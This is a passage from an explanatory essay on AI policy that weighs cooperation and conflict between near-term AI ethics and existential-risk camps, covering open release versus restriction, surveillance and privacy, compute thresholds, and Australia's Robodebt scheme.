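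Narayanan and Kapoor reached roughly this kind of agreement in late 2025 with forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. In a joint article, the two groups still disagreed about how fast AI would develop, but they supported transparency, auditing and reporting, and wanted governments to track the industry better.

Stix and Maas believe that experts have much more influence when they present a united front. They contrast nanotechnology, where a public quarrel in 2003 reduced a complicated subject to a caricature, with two successes. Biologists and lawyers met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to set standards for research on recombinant DNA, and scientists who opposed missile defences helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The examples are suggestive, but three chosen cases can't show how often unity works. The scientists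 in the two successes also broadly agreed about the danger, unlike the AI camps.

An agreement that leaves out each camp's reasons for supporting it can break down when officials apply it. If a law requires an "audit" without saying what auditors must look for, the two camps will have the same argument again when the regulator sets its first budget. The parties should at least write the tests each camp wants into the law.

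Baum would divide the camps differently, with "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, on one side and "intellectualists", who pursue AI for its own sake, on the other. Societalists could work on technical problems that matter for both current and future AI, and encourage other researchers to care about social effects. He suggests emphasising near-term issues, which more people already take seriously, in the hope that researchers would keep caring about social effects as AI became more powerful.

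This alliance might be too broad to be useful, since almost every AI company says it wants to benefit society. Commercial pressure and fear of foreign rivals seem to have held back both agendas more than intellectual curiosity has. Baum also observes that transformative AI competes with nuclear war and climate change, rather than biased software, for the attention of people whose main concern is humanity's distant future.

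### Present harms that feed larger ones

The two agendas overlap more if present harms increase the risk of extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes several ways this could happen without superintelligence. An *existential risk factor* is something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one.

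In one of their examples, social media software promotes content to keep people engaged. This can spread misinformation and deepen political divisions, which makes it harder to pass laws or persuade people to be vaccinated in a pandemic. In another, rivalry between countries over AI could lead developers to neglect safety and could increase the chance of nuclear war. AI surveillance could also help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely, which counts as an existential catastrophe under the broader definition even if nobody dies.

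Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) makes a similar point. It contrasts the usual picture of "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligence causes a catastrophe in one overwhelming event, with accumulative risk, in which harms that people normally call ethical or social build up until they pass a critical threshold.

If this is right, some near-term work also helps prevent extinction. If each unit of near-term work did as much for existential risk as 0.2 units of direct work, an even split of 100 units would give near-term governance 50 and existential risk 60. The 0.2 is invented, however. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen diagram which harms could plausibly lead to catastrophe, but they don't estimate how strong any of these links is.

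The argument also weakens the case for work on wrongful decisions. A family that loses its benefits because of a faulty ranking is seriously harmed, but the link to human extinction is very weak. If present harms mattered only as steps towards extinction, a donor would move money from work on benefits software to work on misinformation and arms races. The case for protecting claimants is stronger if preventing harm to them matters for its own sake.

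### Where a choice is forced

Even when the two camps cooperate well, they conflict on some issues, most clearly on who should have access to powerful models. People who fear superintelligence or biological attacks often want to limit how many organisations can build or obtain such models, for example through licences or a ban on open release. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation and oppose it, preferring *resilience*, a society's ability to absorb and recover from harm.

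They argue that limits would be hard to enforce without drastic controls, because the knowledge needed to build powerful models is widespread and the cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling. They also argue that limits would concentrate AI in a few companies. Hospitals, banks and welfare offices would then depend on the same few models, and one flaw could affect them all. Outside researchers would have fewer models they could examine freely, and people defending computer systems might lack the tools they need.

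Narayanan and Kapoor also think it is often a mistake to rely on the model to prevent misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email may lack the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. An email provider can see where the message came from and how many people received it, so it is better placed to stop fraud.

Those who favour restrictions reply that resilience works best when people can recover from a failure and learn from it. A software company can release a fix within days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes months, and humanity could not recover from extinction. Participants at Bletchley noted that no one can recall a model once its files are public. A government that restricts a model can lift the restriction later, though the companies it has protected may by then be powerful enough to resist.

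The reply is strong for models that give substantial help with biological weapons, and much weaker for models whose main misuse is fraud. Where a restriction is justified, a government can reduce the damage by guaranteeing access for auditors, academic researchers and defenders of computer systems, but this won't remove the conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that open releases and wider competition, which they favour, might make a superintelligence harder to control. In the allocation example, such a measure has a positive strength on one agenda and a negative strength on the other. If 50 units spent on restricting access also undid 15 units of near-term work, near-term governance would end up with 35 units instead of 50.

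Monitoring also conflicts with privacy. To catch someone using a chatbot to plan a biological attack, a company may have to scan everyone's conversations, including those of claimants asking about an illness or a debt. If Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen are right about surveillance, too much monitoring could increase one existential risk while reducing another. Strict limits on how long companies keep conversations, and on sharing them with a benefits department, would help protect privacy and reduce the risk from surveillance.

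Rules triggered by computing power can leave claimants out, though they do not directly harm them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model needs extra scrutiny if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This is a reasonable first filter because a developer can estimate the figure before anyone can test the finished model. But computing power is an imperfect measure even for catastrophic risks. President Biden's 2023 executive order set its general threshold at 10²⁶ operations but used 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, since a much smaller model of that kind might be dangerous.

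Computing power is almost irrelevant to welfare decisions. A spreadsheet could have done the calculation behind Robodebt, the automated scheme Australia's government used between 2015 and 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. The scheme often spread a person's annual income evenly across the year and treated any mismatch with their fortnightly reports as evidence of a debt, although many claimants had irregular earnings. In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$721 million, covering about 470,000 debts.

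Legislators can avoid part of this problem by using two triggers, one for very powerful models and another for important decisions about people. The AI Act does this, with separate duties for high-risk uses such as judging eligibility for benefits. But it covers only software that infers how to produce its results, and Robodebt's fixed arithmetic would probably fall outside that definition. A law meant to protect people from another Robodebt would have to cover automated decisions whether or not the software counts as AI.
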